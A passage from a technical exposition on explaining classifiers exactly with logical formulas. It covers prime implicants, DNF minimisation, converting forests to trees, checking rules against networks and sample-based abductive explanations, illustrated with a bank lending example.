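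The lending rule has five positive rows: 001, 011, 101, 110 and 111. A dash marks a feature that has dropped out.

| Round | Merged | Result | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001 and 011 | 0-1 | $\neg x_1 \wedge x_3$ |
| 1 | 001 and 101 | -01 | $\neg x_2 \wedge x_3$ |
| 1 | 011 and 111 | -11 | $x_2 \wedge x_3$ |
| 1 | 101 and 111 | 1-1 | $x_1 \wedge x_3$ |
| 1 | 110 and 111 | 11- | $x_1 \wedge x_2$ |
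| 2 | 0-1 and 1-1 | --1 | $x_3$ |
| 2 | -01 and -11 | --1 | $x_3$ |

The terms that cannot merge with any other term are the prime implicants, here 11- and --1. The method is exact, but each extra feature doubles the number of rows.

The consensus method works directly on terms, so it doesn't need a truth table. If one term contains $x$ and another contains $\neg x$, their consensus is the "and" of all their other literals, provided those don't contradict each other. The procedure adds each consensus to the formula and deletes any term that contains all the literals of another. When neither step changes anything, the formula is in Blake canonical form.

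The lending tree's two paths to a loan give the formula $x_3 \vee (\neg x_3 \wedge x_1 \wedge x_2)$. Removing $x_3$ from the first term and $\neg x_3$ from the second leaves their consensus, $x_1 \wedge x_2$. This replaces the longer term, giving the lending rule in its usual form, $x_3 \vee (x_1 \wedge x_2)$.

A program can store a huge set of prime implicants in a decision diagram instead of listing them. *Implicit Computation of Filtered Prime Implicants* (Liem and Dubslaff, 2026) builds on an algorithm by Coudert and Madre that splits the function on one feature at a time. Suppose the algorithm splits the lending rule on $x_3$, which is true when the applicant has a guarantor. Everyone with a guarantor gets a loan, and applicants without one need $x_1 \wedge x_2$. The prime implicants that don't mention $x_3$ are those of the condition that guarantees a loan in both cases, which is $x_1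 \wedge x_2$. The case with a guarantor adds the prime implicant $x_3$, and the case without one adds none.

Their new filter removes irrelevant prime implicants by going through the diagram itself and keeping only terms that match at least one valid input. For example, it would remove a forest's prime implicant that applies only to pregnant men. Earlier methods computed all the prime implicants and then examined each one.

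### Choosing which terms to keep

A formula rarely needs all its prime implicants. The bank in the earlier example lends to homeowners with a job and to jobless people with a guarantor. Its formula is $(x \wedge y) \vee (\neg x \wedge z)$, where $x$ is having a job, $y$ is owning a home and $z$ is having a guarantor. The formula has a third prime implicant, $y \wedge z$, which is the consensus of the other two. It is prime because neither $y$ nor $z$ is enough by itself. The bank rejects 010, where $y$ is true, and 101, where $z$ is true. A chart of terms against positive rows shows why the formula doesn't need $y \wedge z$.

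| Term | 001 | 011 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x \wedge y$ | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| $\neg x \wedge z$ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| $y \wedge z$ | | ✓ | | ✓ |

Only $x \wedge y$ covers 110 and only $\neg x \wedge z$ covers 001, so both must stay. Together they cover every row, which makes $y \wedge z$ redundant in the formula, although it is still a correct AXp for the inputs 011 and 111. If the AXp-collecting procedure starts with 111 and frees $x$ first, it records $y \wedge z$, then has to add the other two terms, and ends with one more term than necessary.

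Deleting redundant terms one at a time doesn't always lead to the shortest formula. Take a function that returns 1 unless its three features are all equal. It has six prime implicants, each covering two of the six positive rows. In the formula

$$(x \wedge \neg z) \vee (y \wedge \neg z) \vee (\neg x \wedge z) \vee (\neg y \wedge z)$$

every term covers a row that no other term does, so none can go. Yet $(x \wedge \neg y) \vee (y \wedge \neg z) \vee (z \wedge \neg x)$ describes the same function with three.

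Finding a smallest DNF is hard in general. The decision problem is whether some DNF with at most $k$ literals agrees with a given DNF on all inputs. This has the same $\Sigma_2^P$ pattern as the problem of finding smallest AXps for neural networks, discussed earlier. Christopher Umans proved that it is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in that class.

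*Propositional formula minimization is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete under many-one reductions* (Jaakkola, 2026) extends this kind of result from DNFs to formulas of any shape, which is the general explanation problem described earlier. A weaker version of the theorem, from 2008, allowed each hard problem to be translated into several minimisation questions, whereas the new proof translates it into a single one. The language model GPT-Sol-6.1 found the proof. It starts from the problem of deciding whether, given $n$ DNFs that together are true for every input, some $k$ of them are enough. The translation builds a formula with one extra variable per DNF and makes each mention of these variables add a lot to the formula's size, so that a short equivalent exists exactly when $k$ DNFs suffice.

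Programs that minimise large formulas therefore use heuristics, which keep the exact match but do not guarantee the shortest result. The best-known program, Espresso, repeatedly expands terms, deletes redundant ones, and shrinks terms so that they can expand in a different direction. These steps can reduce the four-term formula above to three terms. Espresso can shrink $x \wedge \neg z$ to the row 100, because another term covers 110, and shrink $\neg y \wedge z$ to 101, because another term covers 001. It can then expand 100 to $x \wedge \neg y$, which also covers 101, and delete the redundant term for 101.

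Minimisers also accept "don't care" inputs, for which the formula may give either output. Marking impossible applicants as "don't care" can shorten the formula a lot, but it is then guaranteed to match the model only for applicants who can exist.

Hitting sets convert a DNF for one class into the DNF for the other, giving the same result as the negation shown earlier. Marques-Silva describes a duality for whole classifiers in which every global AXp contradicts every counterexample.

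### Formulas from single trees

The decision tree paths that lead to a class form an exact DNF for that class. Shortening each path to a prime implicant keeps the match exact, because the shorter term still guarantees the class and covers at least the same inputs.

*A Pinch of XAI from a KR Perspective* (Marquis, Audemard and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a decision tree that recognises *Cattleya* orchids. One path accepts plants with fragrant flowers ($x_1$), one or two leaves ($x_2$), large flowers ($x_3$) and a zigzag stem ($x_4$), which gives the term $x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3 \wedge x_4$. The tree also accepts any plant with a zigzag stem and a different number of leaves, so $x_2$ can be dropped, leaving $x_1 \wedge x_3 \wedge x_4$.

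On real data, paths usually contained few redundant conditions. Marquis and colleagues trained trees on 20 datasets and compared the average length of a path with that of an AXp. The largest reduction was on a dataset of online advertisements, from 33.8 conditions to 30.3. On spam, the average fell from 15.9 to 15.3, and on several datasets the two averages were almost identical. A DNF read from a tree always matches it exactly, but its terms may be long because the tree is deep rather than because its paths contain redundant conditions.

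### Turning a forest into one tree

The largest published successes in finding exact, simple equivalents concern random forests. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, compute the smallest single tree that gives the same class as a forest for every possible input. The forest's thresholds divide the feature space into cells, as described earlier, and the algorithm works on rectangular regions $R$ made of cells. If the forest gives every cell in a region the same class, the region needs no further tests and its depth is 0. Otherwise the smallest possible depth is

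$$\Phi(R) = 1 + \min_{\text{splits of } R}\ \max\big\{\Phi(R_{\text{left}}),\ \Phi(R_{\text{right}})\big\}.$$

The algorithm stores the answer for each region because the same region comes up many times. It can also skip most splits. Moving a threshold to the right enlarges the left region, which can never make that region's tree shallower. So if the left region already needs a tree at least as deep as the right region's, thresholds further to the right can't reduce the overall depth.

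The experiments used forests of ten trees with a depth of at most three. Numeric features had ten levels. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Dataset | Leaves in forest | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Time to find it | Exact tree of least depth | Same tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 leaves | 23 min | 2,279 leaves | 36 leaves |
| COMPAS | 47 | 37 leaves | 0.1 s | 120 leaves | 31 leaves |
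| FICO (credit) | 47 | 39 leaves | 0.2 s | 71 leaves | 16 leaves |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 43 | 12 leaves | 0.01 s | 20 leaves | 13 leaves |
| Pima (diabetes) | 54 | 170 leaves | 18 s | 460 leaves | 79 leaves |
| Seeds | 56 | 215 leaves | 6 s | 451 leaves | 22 leaves |

Each leaf becomes one term, so the pulsar forest has exact DNFs with about 12 terms in total for its two classes. The breast cancer tree is far too large to read, even though the forest was small. Its size has little to do with predicting tumours, since the three-term formula described earlier was about as accurate as the forest on the same public records. Hundreds of leaves reproduce the forest's output for combinations of measurements that seldom or never occur.

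Pruning removes every split that has no training record on one side. After pruning, test accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.6% for breast cancer and stayed the same or rose slightly on the other datasets. But the pruned tree may disagree with the forest in the regions it no longer separates, so it isn't an exact equivalent.

Vidal and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find the smallest tree, or even to check whether a given tree matches the forest. The time needed to find the smallest tree grew exponentially with the number of features, so they also tested a faster method whose tree still matches the forest exactly but may not be the smallest. It samples 1,000 cells from a region and chooses a split from them. If all the sampled cells have the same class, an integer-programming solver either proves that every cell in the region has that class or finds an exception. The method took 0.28 seconds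 on average, and its trees were about 23% deeper than the shallowest possible and had 20% more leaves than the smallest. It also finished within a minute on a dataset with 50 features and more than 130,000 records.

Later work has mostly moved away from a single exact tree, which *PACE* (2026) notes may still be very large in practice. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) removes superfluous trees from boosted ensembles and reweights the rest so that predictions stay the same on every possible input. The result is smaller but still an ensemble, so it can't be read as a list of reasons. *PINE* (2026) compresses ensembles further by guaranteeing the same predictions only on inputs that resemble the data, because matching the ensemble on rare inputs limits how much it can remove.

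### Networks that can be read as formulas

No comparable method turns an ordinary neural network into a short exact formula, but people can train networks to be readable. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) uses a logic whose truth values range from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Its "and" is $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, its "or" is $\min(1, a + b)$ and its "not" is $1 - a$. A neuron that adds up its inputs and limits the sum to the range from 0 to 1 can compute these operations exactly.

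A neuron meets the condition if each of its weights is $-1$, 0 or 1 and its bias, the constant it adds to its sum, has one of two values. Suppose $p$ weights are 1 and $n$ weights are $-1$. If the bias is $1 - p$, the neuron computes the "and" of its inputs, with "not" applied to those that have a negative weight. If the bias is $n$, it computes the "or" of the same terms. When every neuron meets this condition, the formula is an exact translation of the network.

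Two such neurons are enough to express the lending rule. One computes $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, cut off at 0 and 1, which is "stable income and low debt". The other adds $x_3$ to that output with a bias of 0, which is an "or". A neuron that computes $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 1$ meets neither condition. On yes/no inputs it returns 1 when at least two features are 1, so it is neither a plain "and" nor a plain "or". Leandro's method tries to split such neurons into smaller ones. If it can't, it substitutes the closest formula it can find, and the match is only approximate.

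Training rarely produced an exact formula. Leandro tested three training methods on six datasets, with ten runs each, and reports one formula that needed no approximation. It came from the MONK-3 benchmark and amounts to "neither this body shape nor this jacket colour", a DNF with a single term. The formula matches its network exactly and the benchmark's labels in 97.2% of cases. Averaged over ten runs, no method exceeded 71.4% accuracy on any dataset, so readability came with a large loss of accuracy.

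Even an exact Łukasiewicz formula over numeric inputs isn't a DNF of threshold tests. A reader has to do arithmetic to evaluate it. For example, two half-true conditions joined by "and" give $\max(0, 0.5 + 0.5 - 1) = 0$. The operations also add features together, so the boundary between the classes can be slanted, and no finite set of threshold terms matches one that is.

Like the circuit-learning program of Ghoukasian and Kratsios, Łukasiewicz training produces a new network and can't be used to explain one already trained in the ordinary way.

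### Checking a rule set against a network

A DNF, however it was obtained, exactly matches a network if every input that satisfies a term gets class 1 and every input in class 1 satisfies at least one term. Both claims must be proved, and a single counterexample is enough to disprove either.

| Proposed rule for a loan | Counterexample | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | $(1,1,0)$ gets the loan but has no guarantor | A term is missing |
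| Stable income, or guarantor | $(1,0,0)$ has a stable income but the bank refuses | A term is too broad |

Checking a DNF with $t$ terms takes at most $t + 1$ solver calls. One call per term looks for an input that matches the term but gets the other class, which is the same check as for a weak AXp. The final call looks for an input in class 1 that matches no term. If the final call finds such an input, a term is missing, and an AXp of the model's decision on that input supplies it. If one of the earlier calls finds an input, the term is too broad and needs another literal that excludes that input.

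Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, analyses how hard such checks are. A rule there has the form "if the input satisfies $\varphi$, the output satisfies $\psi$", and the conditions can be of three kinds:

- intervals on single features, such as "income between 20,000 and 30,000"
- linear comparisons between features, such as "income is greater than debt"
- counts, such as "at least three of these five conditions hold".

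For all three kinds, checking a rule against a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. Running one counterexample through the network shows that a rule is wrong, but not every correct rule is known to have a short proof. The problem is also co-NP-complete for networks with yes/no inputs and weights of $-1$, 0 and 1.

The proof builds a network whose output reaches 1 only if its input satisfies a given logical formula. The rule "the output always stays below 1" is then correct exactly when nothing satisfies the formula, and deciding that is a standard hard problem. Continuous inputs don't make the check harder than this. Once we know which ReLU units are active and which side of each boundary the input lies on, we can find the input in polynomial time by solving a system of linear constraints.

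Separate rules for each class can contradict each other or leave some inputs uncovered. For example, "grant if there is a guarantor" and "refuse if debt is high" contradict each other for an applicant with a guarantor and high debt, and neither applies to an applicant with low debt and no guarantor. Wurm calls a rule set consistent if some network could satisfy every rule in it, and exhaustive if it allows at most one output for each input. Checking either property is co-NP-hard for all three kinds of condition. A DNF that ends with "otherwise refuse" avoids contradictions and gaps because every input either satisfies a term or doesn't.

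Wurm also proves that a finite set of such rules can completely determine a ReLU network's numerical output only if that output is constant. Wherever the output rises or falls, one can alter the network slightly without breaking any rule. An exact DNF is still possible because it only has to reproduce the class, but it doesn't determine the scores behind the class, so two networks that match the same lending formula exactly can give an applicant different scores.

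## What can be guaranteed when the model can only be queried?

The solver checks in the last two sections need the model itself, written as constraints. A journalist who tests a bank's lending software through its website has only a list of applications and the bank's answers. Any explanation has to be based on this list, and it can be wrong about applications that aren't listed.

### Explanations from a sample

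Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, adapt the AXp to this situation by changing one part of its definition. The guarantee has to hold for a finite sample $T$ of queried inputs instead of the whole feature space. A set of features $X$ is a sample-based weak AXp for input $\mathbf{v}$ with class $c$ if

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in T.\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c$$

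A set of features that passes this test is a sample-based AXp if none of its proper subsets passes. This is the ordinary definition of an AXp, except that it assumes inputs outside the sample cannot occur.

The bank gives 4 points for a stable income, 3 for low debt, 2 for a guarantor and 1 for an existing account, and lends to anyone with at least 5 points. The journalist doesn't know this scoring and has submitted six applications.

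| Applicant | Stable income | Low debt | Guarantor | Account | Decision | Differs from A in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Grant | |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Grant | |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Grant | |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refuse | income, guarantor |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Refuse | income, debt |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Refuse | income, debt, guarantor |

An explanation of A's loan must not fit any refused applicant, so it needs at least one feature from each entry in the last column. The two minimal sets that do this, {income} and {debt, guarantor}, are the sample-based AXps for A.

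Low debt and a guarantor are worth 5 points together, so they do guarantee a loan. A stable income is worth only 4, so the bank would refuse someone with a stable income and nothing else, but the journalist never submitted such an application.

### Finding them quickly

Cooper and Amgoud use the deletion algorithm but replace each solver call with a scan of the sample. For $N$ queried inputs and $n$ features, the time grows as $Nn^2$, because each of the $n$ steps rereads the whole table. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez (2025), in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, reduce this to $Nn$. For each input of another class, their algorithm keeps a count of the features still in the explanation on which that input differs from the one being explained.

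For applicant A, the counters for D, E and F start at 2, 2 and 3. Dropping income lowers them to 1, 1 and 2. Dropping debt as well would lower E's counter to 0, and the explanation would then fit E, so the algorithm keeps debt and restores the counters. It keeps guarantor because dropping it would lower D's counter to 0. It drops account, which appears in none of the differences, and returns {debt, guarantor}. In the reverse order, it returns {income}. Each entry in the table changes a counter at most twice, so the total time is proportional to the size of the table.

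Marques-Silva and colleagues tested their algorithms on 30 public datasets, the largest with more than a million rows. Finding one AXp took at most 71 seconds, not counting the time to reduce the differences to the minimal ones. That reduction took more than eight hours on the slowest dataset, but the algorithm also works without it.

Finding a shortest sample-based AXp is NP-hard. *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, 2026) therefore proposes a heuristic, CovAXp. It prioritizes features that appear in many of the differences, adds a small bonus for values common among inputs of the same class, and backtracks if a choice does not lead to an explanation.

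They trained random forests on 35 datasets and explained ten decisions from each. They also ran Anchors, a popular method that looks for a short rule with high precision on inputs it generates itself. The table covers the 322 of the 350 decisions for which every method finished.

| | Anchors | Counter algorithm | CovAXp | Shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of features | 4.16 | 3.44 | 2.48 | 2.36 |
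| Largest number of features | 54 | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| Average time | 62 s | 0.15 s | 0.11 s | 1.36 s |
| Longest time | 600 s | 2.1 s | 1.07 s | 216 s |
| Sample inputs of other classes that the rule excludes | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sample inputs of the same class that the rule covers | 26% | 5% | 13% | 10% |

CovAXp was nearly as good as the optimum and much faster in the worst case. When the researchers let it exclude only 96% of inputs from other classes, to match the average for Anchors, its rules were shorter than those of Anchors on 30 of 34 datasets. Anchors covered about twice as many same-class inputs as CovAXp did, but it also admitted some inputs from other classes.

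The 100% figures were guaranteed, because the researchers measured them on the same sample the methods used to build their explanations, an advantage Anchors didn't have. The comparison doesn't show how often any of these rules fail on inputs outside the sample, which is what the journalist needs to know.

A short explanation is not necessarily safer either. The fewer features an explanation fixes, the more inputs it covers, and usually nobody has queried most of them. On the journalist's sample, CovAXp would start with income, which appears in all three differences, and stop there with the false explanation.

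### How a new query can refute an explanation

Suppose the journalist now submits an applicant with a stable income and nothing else, and the bank refuses. This applicant differs from A only in debt, guarantor and account, so {income} is no longer sufficient. The sample-based AXps for A become {income, debt}, {income, guarantor}, {income, account} and {debt, guarantor}, which are the four real AXps. Seven of the 16 possible queries were enough to find them, but the journalist cannot know this.

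Marques-Silva and colleagues describe sample-based AXps as optimistic and sample-based CXps as pessimistic. An AXp is a guarantee about every input that fits it, so one computed from a sample assumes that no unseen input contradicts it. Later queries may force it to include more features. A CXp needs no such assumption, because one query can prove that a decision could have been different. Applicant D's refusal proves that A could be refused if income and guarantor changed. Later queries cannot overturn this, but they may show that a smaller change is enough.

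A DNF made from sample-based AXps has the same weakness. In the original sample of six, "stable income" alone covers every approved applicant and no refused one, but it matches the bank's policy for only 13 of the 16 possible applicants.

### Explanations that contradict each other

Two real AXps for different classes never fit the same input, but two sample-based AXps can. In the table, no applicant without a stable income gets a loan, so "no stable income" is a sample-based AXp for E's refusal, and "low debt and a guarantor" is one for A's loan. An applicant with low debt and a guarantor but no stable income fits both, so one explanation implies a loan and the other a refusal.

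Researchers call a method coherent if this never happens. In Cooper and Amgoud's example, a classifier might label a mouse a mammal because mice feed their young milk, and an eagle a non-mammal because eagles lay eggs. These explanations conflict for the platypus, which does both.

In *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) prove that this conflict is unavoidable. No method can give every input in every sample an explanation, leave out every feature that the sample doesn't require, and always be coherent. They suggest allowing features that the sample doesn't require and accepting longer explanations.

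They illustrate the drawback with a dataset of 101 zoo animals described by 16 features. The data support "gives milk" as the reason for classifying the antelope as a mammal and "has feathers" as the reason for classifying the crow as a bird. These explanations are incoherent because nothing rules out a feathered animal that gives milk, which they would place in both classes. One remedy is to keep only explanations that don't overlap with any sample-based explanation for another class. The antelope's explanation then needs 14 of the 16 features, including its four legs, its tail and its lack of venom.

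Another remedy is to train a decision tree that agrees with the classifier on the whole sample, and to explain the tree. The tree classifies the antelope as a mammal because it gives milk, and the crow as a bird because it has feathers and doesn't give milk. These explanations are short and coherent, but they are guaranteed to hold only for the tree, which may differ from the classifier on any input outside the sample.

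### When is an explanation certain?

Mencía, Béjar and colleagues (2026) show in *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus* that a sample-based weak AXp holds for every classifier consistent with the answers so far if and only if the sample contains every input that fits the explanation.

The proof has two cases. If the sample contains the whole region, every input in the region is known to have the right class. If an input is missing, there is a possible classifier that matches the real one on every sampled input but assigns the missing input to another class. The journalist cannot tell the two classifiers apart, and the explanation is false for one of them. The same argument shows that explanations whose whole region has been sampled are the only sample-based ones that stay valid whatever further queries reveal, a property called monotonicity.

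Mencía and colleagues call these explanations consensus-based because one can build them by merging queried inputs, much as Quine's method merges the rows of a truth table. One can check an explanation just by counting inputs. An explanation that leaves three yes/no features free covers eight inputs, so it is certain if the sample contains all eight, each with the right class. To make {debt, guarantor} certain for A, the journalist would have to query the three other applicants with low debt and a guarantor.

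The number of queries needed soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. A rule with three literals on 20 yes/no features leaves 17 features free, so its region has $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ inputs, which is feasible to check if the model is fast and queries are unlimited. On 100 features, the region has $2^{97}$ inputs, or about $1.6 \times 10^{29}$, and checking them at a billion queries per second would take five trillion years. A million queries can cover at most 19 free yes/no features, because $2^{20}$ is more than a million. With that many queries, an explanation for a model with 100 features would have to fix at least 81 of them to be certain.

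The same argument applies to proving that a DNF exactly matches a black box. If nothing is known about the model beyond its answers, the proof requires querying every input in the feature space.

### How long certain explanations are in practice

Mencía and colleagues measured this on three public datasets, treating the labels as a classifier's outputs. The car dataset contains every possible combination of feature values, so its certain explanations are the real weak AXps.

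| | Zoo animals | Chess endgames | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 16 | 36 | 6 |
| Different inputs in the sample | 59 | 3,196 | 1,728 |
| Certain explanations per input, on average | 3.0 | 11.9 | 24.1 |
| Features in an input's shortest certain explanation, on average | 15.0 | 33.7 | 2.1 |
| Features in the shortest one in the dataset | 14 | 31 | 1 |

For the animals and the chess positions, even the shortest explanations described almost the whole input. The chess data cover a tiny part of a feature space with almost 70 billion positions, so no guaranteed explanation could have been short. The researchers still see guaranteed explanations as a useful check on shorter, riskier ones.

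They also enlarged the samples in steps until they covered the whole feature space. On two small datasets with 64 possible inputs, the shortest certain explanations shrank fairly steadily. On the car data, most of the improvement came near the end. The queries were in random order, though, and querying near a particular input should shorten its explanation sooner.

Certain explanations are easy to compute once the model has classified every input in the sample. An input has no more of these explanations than the sample has inputs, so a program can list them all and pick the shortest in polynomial time. For the chess data, listing them for one position and testing which features matter took about two seconds.

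### Facts that a few queries can settle

Some facts about the real AXps of a decision need few queries. Mencía and colleagues prove that a feature belongs to every AXp of a decision if and only if changing that feature alone can change the class. With yes/no features, checking this takes one query per feature. The result also helps someone who has the model as constraints but can't evaluate it as directly, because checking this property from the constraints alone is NP-hard for many types of model.

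For the refused applicant $(1,0,0)$ under the three-feature lending rule, three queries are enough to prove that $\{x_2, x_3\}$ is an AXp. Changing the debt or the guarantor alone leads to a loan, so every AXp contains both. Changing income alone doesn't lead to a loan, so at least one AXp leaves income out. That AXp must be $\{x_2, x_3\}$ because it still contains the other two features.

The test is less informative when a decision has several independent reasons. Applicant A, who has 10 points, still gets the loan after losing any one feature. Four queries show that no feature is in every AXp, but they don't show which combinations of features are sufficient.

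### What prior knowledge about the model can save

The theorem about whole regions assumes that the person querying the model knows only its answers. Any further knowledge reduces the set of classifiers the black box might be. *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2022) defines a black box as a set of classifiers that someone cannot tell apart.

In their example, software accepts or rejects conference papers based on whether they are significant, original, clear and anonymous. An author knows that the software accepts papers with all four qualities, that it rejects papers that aren't anonymous, and that gaining a quality never turns an acceptance into a rejection. The author can therefore be certain, without querying the software, that a lack of anonymity is enough for rejection.

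This knowledge isn't always enough to identify an AXp. Suppose the software accepts a paper that is significant, original and anonymous but unclear. If the software requires anonymity and either originality or clarity, the AXp is {original, anonymous}. If it requires anonymity and significance, the AXp is {significant, anonymous}. All three qualities together guarantee acceptance under both rules but aren't minimal under either, so the author can know a sufficient reason without knowing any minimal one.

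The rule that gaining a quality never hurts is called monotonicity of the model, which is unrelated to the monotonicity of explanations above. It lets the journalist test an explanation with one query instead of querying every input in the region, because each region has a worst case, the input in which every free feature has its least favourable value. To test {debt, guarantor} at the bank with the points system, the journalist would submit an applicant with only low debt and a guarantor. The bank grants the loan, so it would also grant one to every other applicant in the region. To test {income}, the journalist would submit an applicant with only a stable income, and the refusal disproves the explanation.

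Each check on a monotone model takes one query, so the deletion algorithm finds an AXp in at most $n$ queries for $n$ features. With 100 features, that means at most 100 queries instead of about $10^{29}$. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, trace this method to Dana Angluin. They also present an algorithm whose number of queries grows as $k^8 \log n$, where $k$ is the largest number of features in any decision's shortest AXp. Even when $k$ is 3, $k^8$ is 6,561, so the new algorithm probably needs fewer queries only for models with a very large number of features. According to *Certification with an NP Oracle* (2022), Gupta and Manoj later achieved the best possible number of queries for monotone models.

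Knowing that every decision has a short AXp also helps, even if the model isn't monotone. Suppose every decision, for either class, has an AXp of at most three yes/no features. If a proposed explanation is false, its region contains an input of the other class. That input has an AXp of at most three features, so at least one in eight inputs in the region share its class. The chance that 50 random queries in the region all miss these inputs is at most $(7/8)^{50}$, or about 0.13%, however many features the model has.

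The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the length $k$ of the reasons. With reasons of up to ten features, as few as one in 1,024 inputs may be exceptions. Blanc, Koch and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable for arbitrary models.

Queries alone can't establish such prior knowledge with certainty, since a single unqueried input could break the pattern. The knowledge has to come from another source, such as a bank that builds its model to be monotonic and can prove that it is.

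### Accepting a small chance of error

Random queries are far cheaper if a small error is acceptable. Suppose a rule disagrees with the black box on a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs from some distribution. The chance that $N$ independent random queries reveal no disagreement is

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^N \leq e^{-\varepsilon N}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the bound

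$$\varepsilon \leq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N} \quad \text{with confidence } 1 - \delta.$$

If 3,000 random queries show no disagreement, the error is at most about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't depend on the number of features, so 3,000 queries work as well for 100 features as for 20.

The formula applies only if the rule was fixed before the test. A rule fitted to the same 3,000 answers agrees with them by design. The correction is to replace $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(M/\delta)$, where $M$ is the number of rules that the fitting could have produced. An input with 20 yes/no features has $2^{20}$ possible explanations, so the bound for a sample-based AXp from 3,000 random queries rises from 0.1% to about 0.56%.

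This error is measured over all inputs, not just those the explanation covers. If all inputs are equally likely, an explanation with three features covers one eighth of them. An overall error of 0.56% could then mean that the explanation is wrong for 4.5% of the people it applies to. Drawing the test queries only from the inputs the explanation covers gives a more useful bound.

A rule with a very low error rate can still have exceptions. If the model decides differently for just one of the 131,072 applicants in a region, 3,000 random queries there have only about a 2% chance of finding that applicant. Like any fidelity figure, the bound on the error rate holds only for the distribution that the queries came from.

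Random testing can check an explanation but can't find a good one. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives an algorithm that finds one using only queries, for any model with yes/no features. For most inputs, it returns a set of features that fixes the class with high probability. The size of this set depends on the permitted error and the average length of the model's exact reasons, but not on the total number of features. The number of queries is polynomial in all three quantities.

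The algorithm starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that makes the output most stable under noise. Suppose a model returns the parity of two features among 100, and noise flips each feature with a probability of 10%. The output changes if exactly one of the two relevant features flips, which happens 18% of the time. Fixing one of them lowers this to 10%, while fixing any other feature leaves it at 18%, so the algorithm can identify the relevant features. A greedy search for precision can't identify them, because both outputs remain equally likely when any single feature is known. Blanc, Lange and Tan point out that the search in Anchors could therefore add all 98 irrelevant features.

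Their guarantee assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which they call the main limitation of their work. Real applicants are not spread evenly over all combinations of income, debt and age, so the explanation might often fail for them.

### Learning the whole formula

Finding a DNF that matches the whole black box takes more than explaining one decision. In *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), Angluin studied learners that can ask two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks for the class of one input, which anyone with access to a black box can do. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete formula and receives either confirmation that it matches everywhere or an input on which it fails.

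For monotone models, these two kinds of question are enough to learn the exact DNF quickly. The learner follows the AXp-collecting procedure from the previous section, but uses equivalence queries instead of the solver to find uncovered applicants. It first proposes that the bank refuses everyone. Each counterexample is an approved applicant, and the deletion algorithm turns it into a new term with at most one membership query per feature. A monotone DNF with ten terms on 100 features therefore takes at most 11 equivalence queries and 1,000 membership queries.

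Learning is harder when literals can be negated, because no single query gives the worst case for a region. In the 1990s, Nader Bshouty proved that the learner can still succeed in polynomial time if the function has both a small DNF and a small CNF (an "and" of "or"s). Negating a DNF for refusals gives a CNF of the same size for loans, so Bshouty's condition is that both classes have short DNFs. Cooper and colleagues' theorem guarantees this for classifiers whose decisions all have short AXps. The bank with ten separate routes to a loan does not meet the condition, because its refusals need 1,024 terms. Bshouty's algorithm returns a formula with one more layer than a DNF, so someone still has to simplify it to get a list of reasons.

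Other work limits only the number of terms, $t$, in the DNF for one class. Learning theorists call such a formula a "$k$-term DNF", which is different from a $k$-DNF. In 1992, Avrim Blum and Steven Rudich gave an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of features but exponential in $t$. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNF with membership and equivalence queries* (2025), by Josh Alman and colleagues, reduces the exponent from order $t$ to roughly order $\sqrt{t}$. Its algorithm outputs a weighted vote over features that it constructs, which computes the same function as the DNF but isn't written as one.

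### Who can answer an equivalence query?

A bank's website that returns loan decisions answers only membership queries. Answering an equivalence query requires checking whether a proposed formula matches the model on every input. The bank could do this with a solver and publish only the counterexamples, which would let outsiders obtain an exact formula without seeing the model's weights. They would have to trust the bank's final answer that the formula matches, or have a regulator with access to the model run the check.

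Without such help, random queries can replace equivalence queries, as Angluin noted. The learner tests each proposed formula on random inputs and uses any input on which the formula and the model disagree as the counterexample. For the monotone DNF with ten terms, about 5,400 random queries for each of the 11 tests are enough to keep the final error below 0.1% with 95% confidence. With the membership queries, the total is about 60,000 queries for a model with 100 features. The formula may match the model exactly, but the learner has proved only that it is probably close on inputs from the test distribution.

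Real applicants can also supply counterexamples. If the bank publishes a formula as its lending policy, anyone whose decision contradicts the formula can report it. If the model is equivalent to a monotone DNF of ten terms and the bank revises its formula with Angluin's method, it would need at most ten such reports to reach an exact match. However, nobody would know when the formula had become exact, because a missing term might concern people who rarely apply.

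## How do local rule methods approximate a sufficient reason?

Most rule methods for black boxes give up certainty and look for a short rule that is nearly always right around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, describe the best known of them. An anchor is a set of the input's feature values for which the model nearly always repeats its decision, even when the other features change at random. For an input $\mathbf{v}$, a rule $A$ that fits $\mathbf{v}$ is an anchor if

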